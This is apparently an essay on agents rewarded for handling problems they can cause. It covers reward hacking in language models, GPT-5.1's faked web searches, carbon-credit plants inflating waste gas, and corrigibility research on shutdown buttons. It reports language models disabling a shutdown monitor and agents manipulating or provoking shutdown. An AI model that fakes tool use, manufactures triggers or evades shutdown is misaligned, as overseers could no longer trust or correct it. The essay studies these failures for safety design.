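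This was a single short run, but it fits the earlier finding that models learn only the exploits they happen to find. When the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong, Qwen3-8B reached a right answer only about 4% of the time. Unintentional mistakes therefore rarely earned the extra reward, so the model had little chance to learn that mistakes could increase its reward.

Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained two models with SCoRe, using α = 10. Qwen3-8B's first answers were slightly better than after training for accuracy alone, at 55.3% against 54.1%. Gemma-2 9B's were worse, at 32.9% against 37.0%, though still above the untrained model's 27.0%. SCoRe spends half its training keeping first answers from changing, which could explain Gemma's shortfall even if the model planted no errors. The result also varied a good deal between runs.

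None of this shows that a model makes mistakes deliberately. Worse first answers wouldn't be enough to show it, because a model's score would fall the same way whether it had stopped trying on its first attempt or knew the answer and gave a different one. An experimenter could try to distinguish these cases by telling the trained model that it has only one attempt. If it then gave the right answers, it had been withholding them.

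### Searching the web without needing to

Training can also reward a response whether or not the event it responds to has occurred. For example, in a passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI reports that a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI says this behaviour, which it named "Calculator Hacking", accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

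The trigger for a web search is a question that needs one. Users wrote the questions, so GPT-5.1 didn't manufacture the trigger. It imitated the response by opening a browser for arithmetic, and the faulty reward did not depend on whether a search was necessary. Rewarding only necessary searches would have removed that incentive. But the same fix could reward an agent that plans its own work for making a search necessary, for example by throwing away notes it will need later.

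OpenAI found the behaviour with an evaluation built from the traffic of the earlier GPT-5. One reason to test models this way, according to its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that evaluation suites written before release may be too narrow to cover everything that could lead a new model to misbehave.

### Rewarding confessions

A model can truthfully confess to misconduct only if it has misbehaved, just as it can correct its own mistake only if it has made one. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a confession, a report on how well it had kept to its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the main answer.

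Let B be the average reward for an honest report of bad conduct and G the average reward for an honest report of good conduct. If the main answer's return includes the confession's reward with weight γ, misbehaving in order to confess gains γ(B − G), minus any reward the misconduct loses on the main answer. OpenAI's design protects against this in two ways: it keeps the two rewards separate, which sets γ to 0, as in SCoRe, and it rewards the confession only for honesty, which in principle makes B equal to G.

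In practice, B and G also depend on how reliably the grader recognises honesty. An admission identifies a particular fault that the grader can look up, but to accept a clean report, the grader must conclude that no fault exists. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of true admissions but only 80% of true clean reports, and each accepted report earns a reward of 1. B then exceeds G by 0.15. With γ at 0, this gap doesn't reward the main answer for misconduct. But the same network writes both the answer and the report, so a careful designer would check whether misconduct became more common after training.

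The gap does create an easier way to gain reward, which is to behave well and confess anyway. With these numbers, false confessions increase the expected reward if the grader accepts more than 80% of them. Like GPT-5.1's pretended searches, a false confession would be a response without the event that is supposed to trigger it. Before training, a designer can test whether the grader accepts false confessions by giving it true and false reports on conversations where the model's conduct is already known.

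## What happens when people are paid to deal with problems they can cause?

When Joshua Gans, an economist, rewarded his daughter for using the toilet, she managed to go every 20 minutes, all day. A few years later, he offered her a treat every time she helped her little brother go. At 11, she recalled in the Planet Money podcast episode *Allowance, Taxes And Potty Training* (2010) that she had noticed "the more that goes in, the more comes out", and had given him buckets of water.

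Some of her brother's toilet visits were natural triggers, because he would have needed to go anyway, and the water caused additional ones. A parent who checked each visit would have found nothing wrong, because the boy did need to go and his sister did help him.

This is only a family anecdote. People also tell stories about bounties on cobras or rats, but these rarely come with records of how many animals anyone bred. Much better records exist for a group of chemical factories that earned money by destroying their own waste gas.

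### A waste gas worth more than the product

The factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also an ingredient in some plastics. The process also produces an unwanted by-product, HFC-23, typically 1.5 to 4% of the refrigerant's weight. Plants usually vent it when no rules or payments apply. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas, and the carbon-credit rules counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

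Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Polluters in richer countries bought these credits to meet their own targets. In 2005, the UN's climate body, UNFCCC, put the cost of earning a credit by destroying HFC-23 at under 50 cents. The CDM Methodologies Panel's 2011 note *Approaches for AM0001* assumed that a plant that already had an incinerator would have running costs of one cent per credit and sell each credit for about $7.

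At those prices, a plant received $81,900 for burning a tonne of HFC-23 and spent $117 on burning it. The Chinese government took 65% of the revenue in tax (Munnings, Leard and Bento, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, 2016), which still left the plant more than $28,000. Making extra HFC-23 used up ingredients that could have become refrigerant, but a tonne of refrigerant sold for only about $1,200 to $2,200 in China in 2008. In the two-state model, this means the net pay for each trigger was many times the cost of causing it.

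### What plants did at the limits

The scheme's experts foresaw the temptation and added two limits. A plant could earn credits only on as much refrigerant as it had made in its best year between 2000 and 2004. It could count waste only up to 3% of that refrigerant, or up to its lowest annual waste rate from the same period if that was lower. Plants built later could not join, so nobody could build a new factory to collect credits. Below the limits, an extra tonne of waste still earned the full amount.

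Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to tighten the rules, analysed 163 monitoring reports from the plants. Most plants ran at or just above the highest waste rate that earned credits, but their rates had varied much more before the scheme.

Something close to an experiment occurred when two plants used up their yearly production allowance early and then ran for a whole reporting period in which they could not earn credits for waste. Both cut their waste rates well below the limit. One of them, in Changshu, China, ran above its limit whenever it could earn credits, and its lowest earlier rate was 1.64%. Over five months without credits it averaged 1.1% while making refrigerant at its usual pace, according to the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*. If the plant could have run at 1.1% all along, about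 a third of the waste it received credits for was avoidable.

Another Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit. It then cut back or shut down, and started again on 1 May, when its next crediting year began. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) also described production stopping at the limit, and concluded that the credit rules, not market demand, determined how much refrigerant such plants made.

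The scheme's expert panel found the allegations correct for specific plants but not for all, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, from November 2010. Some plants may have scheduled annual maintenance for after they reached the limit. The rules also let operators measure the waste stream several times and report whichever value suited them, so some of the clustering near the limit may have come from selective measurement. Two plants made less refrigerant than they could have earned credits on. Carbon Market Watch suggested that their managers either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to exploit it.

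A limit based on past output can also reward people for inflating their output during the period used to set it. Munnings and colleagues point out that the programme became public in 2003, while the reference period ran to the end of 2004. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of that period. Rising demand for refrigerant could also explain this, and the panel called the evidence inconclusive.

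### How much of the gas was extra?

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics overlooked the gas that plants with incinerators burned above their limits, for which the plants got no credit. They compared the credits of 12 plants, 11 of them in China, with three guesses at what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. The figures below are in tonnes of HFC-23 for 2006 to 2013.

| Without the scheme | Credited, but no real reduction | Real reduction, but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
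|---|---|---|---|
| Plants gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Waste grows modestly until 2008, then levels off | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| Waste keeps growing fast | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They consider the middle row the most plausible and conclude that the scheme did the climate little net harm. But even in that row, about one credit in seven paid for burning gas that would not otherwise have existed. These credits were offset only because the plants also burned a similar amount of gas without being paid.

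The estimates depend heavily on the guesses. The growth rate in the middle row came from a single industry expert, and the one in the last row includes growth from new factories, although all 12 plants were old. All three projections start from what each plant emitted in 2002, so they do not separately account for a plant like the one in Changshu, which could cut its waste rate when it had no reason to keep it high.

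### Four Russian plants lose their limits

A parallel scheme, Joint Implementation, covered industrialised countries. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises a study that Schneider and Kollmuss published in *Nature Climate Change* that year. The study covered four plants at two Russian sites. Two made HCFC-22 and two made sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which is used in electrical equipment and is an even stronger greenhouse gas than HFC-23.

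Two projects, covering three of the plants, began with the CDM's limits but dropped them in June 2011, retroactively from January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste jumped to unprecedented levels at these plants and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not higher production. Waste also rose far above historical levels at the fourth plant, which never had limits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one site reached 16.9% of useful output, compared with 2% before the credits.

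The study estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79% of the credits issued for periods without limits. It had no comparison group of plants outside the scheme. But rising demand can't easily explain why waste grew much faster than output, or why each plant's waste rose just when extra waste began to earn credits.

The records are less trustworthy. Some reports show more HFC-23 going into the incinerator than the plant produced, and some list negative leaks, which are physically impossible. The auditor accepted these figures, so part of the reported increase may not have happened.

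Host countries had little reason to block undeserved credits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, explains that they could approve their own projects and issue the credits themselves. The collapse of Soviet industry had also left Russia with such a loose emissions target that it could give away undeserved credits without having to cut emissions elsewhere.

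### A lower cap, then a ban

For the CDM plants, Carbon Market Watch proposed counting waste only up to 0.2% of refrigerant production. It calculated that a plant that had already paid for its incinerator would still profit from burning all its gas if credits sold for only $1. The CDM chose 1%, which is about the lowest rate a plant can reach without burning the gas. Under this cap, a plant has nothing to gain from a higher waste rate. It can still gain by making more refrigerant, but each tonne now brings at most 117 credits instead of 351. (The next section takes up caps as a general way to design rewards.)

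The panel also examined a more generous option, which shows how easily the old incentive can return. Some sites had newer production lines that could not earn credits. Under this option, a site could count waste up to 1.2% on its old lines if it also burned enough gas from its newer lines to offset the extra credits.

Suppose the old lines make 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, so the higher rate is worth 702,000 extra credits, or about $4.9 million. The site gets this bonus only if there is enough waste gas to burn. A new line making 2,000 tonnes at a waste rate of 2% produces gas equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is too little to qualify. The site could qualify by raising the new line's waste rate to 3%. (The panel's note gives 2.5%, but that would not be enough.) The panel noticed the problem and proposed a minimum size for the new lines.

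The 1% cap applied only when a plant renewed its crediting period, so each plant stayed under the old rules until then. New Zealand banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in December 2012, and the European Union did so after April 2013. A ban removes the reason to make extra waste, but it also ends the payment for destroying waste that plants would produce anyway. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants could release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and went back to venting HFC-23.

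That threat gives plants some power over the regulator. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a reply to Schneider, models this as a game with two moves. A developer first decides whether to start a polluting project that is profitable only with credits. The regulator then decides whether to issue them. The regulator would prefer that the project never start, and may announce in advance that it won't issue credits. But once the gas exists, the developer will vent it if refused credits, so the regulator issues them. The developer foresees this and starts the project. Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help the regulator, because a developer who always produces gets the highest possible payoff every time.

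The model explains why regulators find it hard to refuse, but it overstates their weakness. The CDM kept new factories out, and the EU and New Zealand stopped accepting the credits even though plants might then vent their gas. Calel suggested finding a way for the regulator to commit itself in advance or, failing that, adopting Schneider's proposal to pay for destruction directly from an international fund.

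### Why insurers care who lit the fire

Insurance also pays people when something goes wrong, and an owner can easily set fire to a building. The payment normally can't exceed the loss, so a fire leaves the owner no richer. Insurers also normally refuse to pay for losses the insured caused on purpose. Britain's Marine Insurance Act of 1906, for example, frees the insurer from liability for any loss "attributable to the wilful misconduct of the assured". But policies usually cover carelessness, since people buy insurance partly against their own mistakes. An insured owner therefore has less reason to be careful, much as the robot in the two-state model gained by filling its buckets to the brim.

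The rule against paying for deliberate losses matters most when a building is worth less to its owner than the insurance would pay. Suppose the owner values it at 100 and the policy pays 150. An owner who burns it down gains 50 if the insurer pays and loses 100 if the insurer proves arson. On average, the owner gains unless the insurer can prove arson in at least a third of cases. If a convicted owner also suffers a punishment as bad as losing another 350, proof in one case out of ten is enough to remove the average gain. If the policy pays 100, the owner never gains from arson, even if the insurer can't prove it.

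Arson is hard to prove because a deliberate fire can leave the same ruin as an accidental one, and fire destroys much of the evidence. The insurer must show both what happened and what the owner intended. In 2011, armed men boarded the tanker *Brillante Virtuoso* off Yemen, and a fire wrecked the ship. The insurers argued that the owner had staged the attack, but the High Court in London did not agree until 2019.

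Honest customers also suffer if an insurer is too suspicious. Suppose ten fires in a thousand are deliberate, and an investigator recognises nine but also wrongly suspects 5% of the accidents. The investigator then suspects about 59 owners, of whom about 50 are innocent. An insurer that refused to pay any of them would avoid paying nine fraudulent claims, but it would also break its promise to about 50 people who had lost their homes.

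### What changes when the agent is a machine

Most people who could profit from arson don't commit it, partly because the insurer might prove it, but also because they might go to prison, lose their reputation, or think it wrong. An artificial agent has no such deterrents unless its training supplies them or something similar. A payment rule that works for people may therefore fail for machines, because other deterrents also help keep people honest.

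The gas plants are a closer comparison than the arsonist. No law stopped the Changshu plant from running at a higher waste rate than it needed to, and the plants reported their rates in public documents. With little to restrain them from law or public opinion, many managers ran their plants up to the limits, as you would expect from the incentive. Managers could work out the incentive by reading the rules, and a language model that sees how its work earns reward could work it out too. A robot that learns by trial and error might never discover it.

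A designer can turn off the reward in some test runs and compare the number of triggers, though it is harder to work out which individual triggers the agent caused. The climate regulators couldn't run such a test, and they learned how the Changshu plant would run without credits only because it happened to use up its allowance early. A designer can also fix the reward before training and, unlike Calel's regulator, doesn't have to reward the agent for cleaning up a mess just because the mess already exists. Users who reward the agent with praise or high ratings will find it harder to withhold that reward, because they usually see only that the floor was dirty and the robot cleaned it.

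## Can the reward be set so that causing the trigger gains nothing?

A designer who can't tell which messes a robot caused can still try to set the reward so that the robot gains nothing by causing one. In the two-state model, the robot spills because each mess earns it a reward of 10 for cleaning, minus its effort and the penalty for the dirt, for a net gain of 7 (N = 7). A remedy should remove that gain without giving the robot a reason to suppress triggers instead.

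The obvious first step is to penalize spilling. *Agents and environments*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, raises the idea of a large penalty for an agent that dumps dirt in order to clean it up. In the model, a penalty of 5 per spill lowers the average reward for spilling to 0.5 per step, below the 0.64 for waiting. But the robot can still average 1.17 by filling its buckets to the brim, which doubles the chance of a mess, and it still has no reason to lock the paint cupboard.

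In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to such penalties in general and would rather remove what an agent gains by misleading its programmers. As long as that gain remains, a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading the programmers that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Paying for a clean floor

The simplest way to remove the gain is to stop rewarding cleaning and penalize the robot for every step on which the floor is dirty. With R = 0 and a penalty of d = 1 per dirty step, the robot loses 3 on each mess (2 for effort and 1 for the dirt), so it has no reason to make one. It still cleans up natural messes, because it would lose 1 per step by leaving the floor dirty but loses an average of only 0.27 per step by waiting for messes and cleaning them.

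The designer doesn't have to set this charge, d, precisely. The robot prefers cleaning a mess to living with it whenever d is greater than pk, the chance of a new mess multiplied by the effort of cleaning. Here pk is 0.2. The robot puts effort into guarding only when d exceeds 9, so any charge between 0.2 and 9 produces the same behaviour. If locking the cupboard takes no effort, the robot locks it, which the owner should welcome.

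Rewarding the state of the floor is difficult because designers need a way to measure it that the robot can't interfere with. Suppose the designer penalizes visible dirt, and the robot can pull a rug over a mess with an effort of 0.5. Each mess then lowers its net reward by 1.5 instead of 3, so it covers the dirt.

### Charging for the mess what the cleaning will pay

A designer may still want to give a reward at the moment of cleaning, because it tells a learning robot at once that it has done something useful. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

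γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor per step. To give the robot a reward of R for cleaning, the designer sets Φ to −R for a dirty floor and 0 for a clean one. The formula then also gives a penalty when the floor becomes dirty.

| What happens to the floor | Added reward | With R = 10 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| clean, becomes dirty | −γR | −9 |
| dirty, becomes clean | R | 10 |
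| stays dirty | R − γR | 1 |
| stays clean | 0 | 0 |

A robot that spills loses 9 at once and earns 10 a step later. That 10 is worth 9 at the time of the spill, so the two cancel. They also cancel if the robot leaves the mess for a step before cleaning, since −9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 0. Without discounting, the penalty and the reward are both 10, and N falls from 7 to −3. The averages are then the same as if cleaning earned no reward. Waiting has the highest average, at −0.27, compared with −1 for guarding and −2 for spilling.

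The formula has to replace the old reward of 10 for cleaning. If the designer adds the formula to the old reward instead, the robot gets 20 for cleaning and loses 10 for the mess, so N is 7 again.

Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form never change the optimal policy, whatever potentials the designer picks. They also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer must know more about the environment to rule this out. They traced well-known failures of reward design to additions that didn't have this form. The reward that led the bicycle to ride in circles was one such addition, and so was the Pokémon agent's healing reward, which had no matching penalty for lost health. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to describe every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies.

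By the same theorem, the added reward cannot give the robot a reason to clean if it had none before. Suppose there is no penalty for dirt (d = 0). The robot loses 10 when the first mess appears and could get it back by cleaning, but then it would lose another 10 at the next mess, and each clean-up takes effort. Over a long run, it does better to leave the floor dirty. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these additions makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates. Adding a reward of 10 for cleaning in this way is therefore like starting the robot off with the belief that a dirty floor is 10 worse than a clean one. That can speed up learning, but experience will eventually correct the belief.

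If a mess appears on the last step of a run, the robot has no time to earn back the charge. With R = 20, the expected charge on that step is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the robot would give up 1 unit of reward to guard the floor, which it wouldn't do earlier in the run. The designer can avoid this by setting the potential to zero once the run is over.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler additions to the reward that lack this guarantee and can change the best policy. This may do little harm when a robot is learning to run, since it can't gain much by falling over on purpose if it gets no reward for getting back up.

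### Paying for only the first few messes

A designer who wants to keep a real reward for cleaning could limit how often the robot can earn it. Amodei and colleagues list caps among possible defences against reward hacking, and note that the cap may have to apply to the total reward instead of the reward at each step. A cap limits how many messes are worth making, but the robot may still make some to reach it.

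Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for the first mess it cleans in each shift and nothing for later ones. It has ten steps in which a first mess can appear, and one more to clean it. The robot does best to spill only on the tenth step, and only if no mess has appeared by then, as it did when every run had to contain a mess. Spilling then brings it 7 − 1 = 6, while waiting brings it 0.7 on average, so it again spills in about 39% of shifts. This is far less often than every other step, but the robot still makes messes to get the reward.

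The cap works better when natural messes would almost always reach it. With fifty chances for a first mess instead of ten, the robot spills in 0.6% of shifts. Similarly, the 1% cap on waste gas removed the plants' reason to raise their waste rate because they could hardly produce less than that. For rare events, no useful cap is low enough. If messes appear on one step in a thousand, a robot with ten chances and a cap of one spills in 99% of shifts.

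Once the robot has been rewarded, N drops to −3 for the rest of the shift. If the robot loses nothing by locking the cupboard, it leaves the cupboard unlocked until it has been rewarded for a mess, then locks it. Similarly, a helper paid only for the first few calls of the day would welcome calls in the morning and unplug the telephone in the afternoon.

### The shutdown button

The robot gains nothing by spilling if N is zero or below, and nothing by suppressing messes if N is zero or above, so the designer could aim for exactly zero. In the running example this means a reward of 3, which we can calculate only because we know the robot's effort and the penalty.

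Researchers have studied this balance most closely for a different trigger, a button that tells an agent to shut down. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. They want the agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, but not to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Within these limits, it should do its normal job.

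In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its ordinary payoff if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the ordinary payoff is 10 and the programmers would press with probability 0.4. The agent can lower that probability to 0.2 or raise it to 0.6, but either change reduces the ordinary payoff to 9.

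| Payoff for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | **7.6** | 4.8 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 15 | 12 | 10.2 | **12.6** |

The agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed if the payoff for shutting down is below 6, and tries to get it pressed if the payoff is above 12. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist when the agent has manipulative options of this kind. They consider payoffs above the upper threshold especially dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might manufacture the trigger by doing something harmful to make the programmers press it.

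As the agent loses less by manipulation, the two thresholds approach 10, just as the cleaning robot's thresholds approached zero. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers the extreme case, in which the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. If such an agent also meets some fairly standard conditions on its preferences, it reliably prevents the press when it prefers the outcome without a press, and causes the press when it prefers the outcome with one.

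Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the balance with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that it loses 2 for each petrol car, so it switches to electric cars. People press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies for an earlier or later press, which takes a tenth of its output. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2, for an earlier press when it was above 2, and not at all when it was 2.

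The designers would have to set the right number in the reward before the agent starts work. Holtman points out that if they waited until the button is pressed to choose the number, the agent could lobby them about that choice too.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed letting the agent work out the balance from its own estimates. In his example, an AI is wired to explosives, and a person watching it holds the detonator. If the AI expects to lose from an explosion, it has a reason to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to remove that reason by making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

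His method takes all the possible worlds that share a history up to some event. Let U₁ be the average utility of those in which the event happens and U₀ the average of those in which it doesn't. In every world where the event happens, the designer adds U₀ − U₁ to the agent's utility. If the agent would expect a utility of 3 with the explosion and 10 without it, the correction is 7. Both outcomes are then worth 10 to the agent on average, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of an explosion. The designer doesn't need to understand the agent's goals to do this.

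Soares and colleagues apply a version of the correction to their button. In the example above, shutting down becomes worth 10 if the agent has left the button alone, and 9 if it has given up 1 unit of value to influence it. The total value is therefore 10 if the agent leaves the button alone, and 9 if it acts to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can't change the correction, so its best remaining action is to shut down.

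For the cleaning robot, the correction is a penalty of 7 when a mess appears, which makes N zero. The robot then averages 0 if it waits, −0.5 if it spills and −1 if it guards. It still cleans, because the penalty has already been applied and cleaning earns a reward of 10 for an effort of 2. The correction subtracts only what the robot would have gained from the mess, whereas potential-based shaping subtracted 10 and left the robot slightly worse off for each mess.

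*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a trigger that the agent can easily cause. A robot at the entrance to a concert gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and each visitor has a two-thirds chance of being correctly judged as over or under 18 by appearance. A person checks 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake found. Its expected reward per visitor is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody.

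One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies applies a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar. The correction takes away the reward the robot expects from serving drinks and gives it the reward it would have expected from continuing at the door. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, so it hands them out as honestly as it would if it never worked at the bar. At the bar, it serves whoever has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to protect it. They suggest altering the correction slightly so that the robot would lose a little by deleting it.

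### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found that a compensated agent can still gain from causing the trigger. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average payoff without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth that same average, so the agent also gets 10 after tails, which doubles its expected utility.

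An agent like this would take wild gambles and get itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't build an arm to press the shutdown button, it could commit itself to doing damage after each disappointing outcome so that people would press the button for it.

The problem comes from comparing lucky cases without a press to unlucky cases with one. Armstrong's original formula compares worlds that share a history up to the event, so it would compare tails with tails. But with the arm in place, the coin can't land tails without a press, so the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned about this and preferred events whose probability the agent can't alter, such as quantum measurements. An agent that can't alter the trigger's probability, though, doesn't need the correction. Soares and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button,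 instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody did, but they leave this for later work.

Their other objection is that the correction removes the agent's reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy building machines, and for an extra cost of 1 it could make them stop safely when somebody presses the button. Without this, a shutdown would cause damage worth 1,000. The agent skips the work because the correction rises to cover the damage, so it is no worse off if the button is pressed and has saved 1 if it isn't.

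This is a serious problem for conditional tasks in general, because responding well often requires preparation. If the cleaning robot's mop breaks, a mess becomes less valuable to the robot and the penalty for a mess falls by the same amount, so the robot has no reason to repair the mop until there is something to clean. A fire brigade made indifferent to fires in this way would have no reason to maintain its hoses between fires.

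Exact indifference is also fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple form of it in which the agent leaves its button alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce the agent's reward. If the agent had some small use for the button's parts, it would take the button apart. Likewise, an indifferent cleaning robot would fill its buckets to the brim if that saved it any effort. At N = −3, it would do so only if that saved more than about 0.27 per step.

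### Later replies

Holtman proposes a safety layer that applies corrections throughout an agent's life. Using a general mathematical model, he proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of worlds without hostile forces. His agents meet all five conditions set by Soares and colleagues and have a reason to protect the main parts of the layer. He warns that strong hostile forces could break it. In a later paper, he describes an agent that provably meets the conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

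In an example from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent on its way to a target crosses a square that may send a request to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent detours to a button that disables the requests. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent keeps going back over the square until a request comes.

Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without losing reward, so it never needs to take a detour to avoid one. Each time it acts, the agent chooses a move and a setting, "refuse" or "accept". The designer estimates what each move would be worth with the setting at "refuse", and gives the agent that much reward as soon as it chooses the move, whichever setting it picks. The agent also gets a small bonus for choosing "accept". If going straight to the target is worth 10 when the agent refuses requests, and a detour is worth 9, the best choice is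 to go straight and accept, for a reward of 10 plus the bonus. The agent gets the bonus even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson tested this in another small grid world, where agents earned rewards for picking fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision led to a request to update the agent's goal. Agents given a large reward for updates did nearly as well as those trained with his method, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after supervised unripe fruit to get the update. This is better evidence of trigger manufacture in a trained agent than most of the game examples, because the test compared different reward schemes.

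Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When he told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When he instructed them to pursue the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, though they cheated about as often. These figures measure only attempts to avoid shutdown, since the models had nothing to gain from causing it. Hudson also changed only the models' instructions, not their training.

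The method works only if the agent can actually refuse without losing anything. Hudson notes that it also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests in ways that leave it no worse off, so he advises designers to make sure interference leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

Some researchers avoid compensation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with ranked goals. Leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Truthfulness also ranks above the task, which removes the incentive to give people false reasons to press the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the agent separate actions for blocking and causing its shutdown, and looks for conditions under which it never prefers either. *The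 Veto Variable* (2026) still lists building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

### Leaving the trigger out of the calculation

Indifference changes what the trigger is worth to the agent. A designer can instead change how the agent evaluates its actions, so that their effect on the trigger doesn't count. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for "delicate states", which are parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs.

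One method uses a causal influence diagram and cuts the first part of the path that leads from the agent's decision through the delicate state to its utility. It scores each action by the reward the action would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects such paths with intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

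Suppose a robot makes one choice on a clean floor and then cleans up any mess. Its default is to wait, which leaves a 10% chance of a mess, so it scores every action as if the chance were 10%. At N = 7, waiting scores 0.7, while spilling and guarding both score −0.3. At N = −20, waiting scores −2 and the other two score −3. Spilling and guarding always score 1 less than waiting, so the robot waits whatever N is, and the designer doesn't have to choose N carefully.

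The designer has to choose the variable carefully. If the delicate state is "the floor is dirty", the calculation also ignores the robot's ability to clean the floor, and a robot that gains only from a clean floor stops cleaning. The designer needs one variable for the arrival of a mess and another for whether the mess is still there, and should cut only the path through arrivals. This is easier with requests, because a request and its answer are already separate events.

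In Farquhar and colleagues' first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that scores its actions as if the person stayed put takes the long way. It never pushes the person in order to clear the path, but it takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason, or if it pushes them in by accident.

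Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated systems that recommend articles. Users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them, so a system can earn more clicks by making users' tastes predictable. They treated tastes as delicate but left the systems free to win users' loyalty. Across 100 repetitions, users' tastes drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The method increased training time by less than 15%.

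Tastes still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the agent's reason to influence the state, but not the side effects of its actions. A robot trained this way would fill its buckets to the brim whenever that saved effort, just as an indifferent one would. The designer also needs a causal model of the environment, because experiments alone can't reveal most of these path effects over more than one step, although a simulator can calculate them.

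### Spills and calls for help

The owner usually wants the robot to help prevent harmful triggers as well as avoid causing them. A robot that loses reward for every mess will lock the paint cupboard if doing so takes little enough effort. A compensated robot, or one that ignores its effect on messes, will make no effort to lock it, even if the next spill would ruin the building. So for spills, leaks and fires, a reward based on the state of the floor or the building is better than indifference, as long as the robot can't hide the damage.

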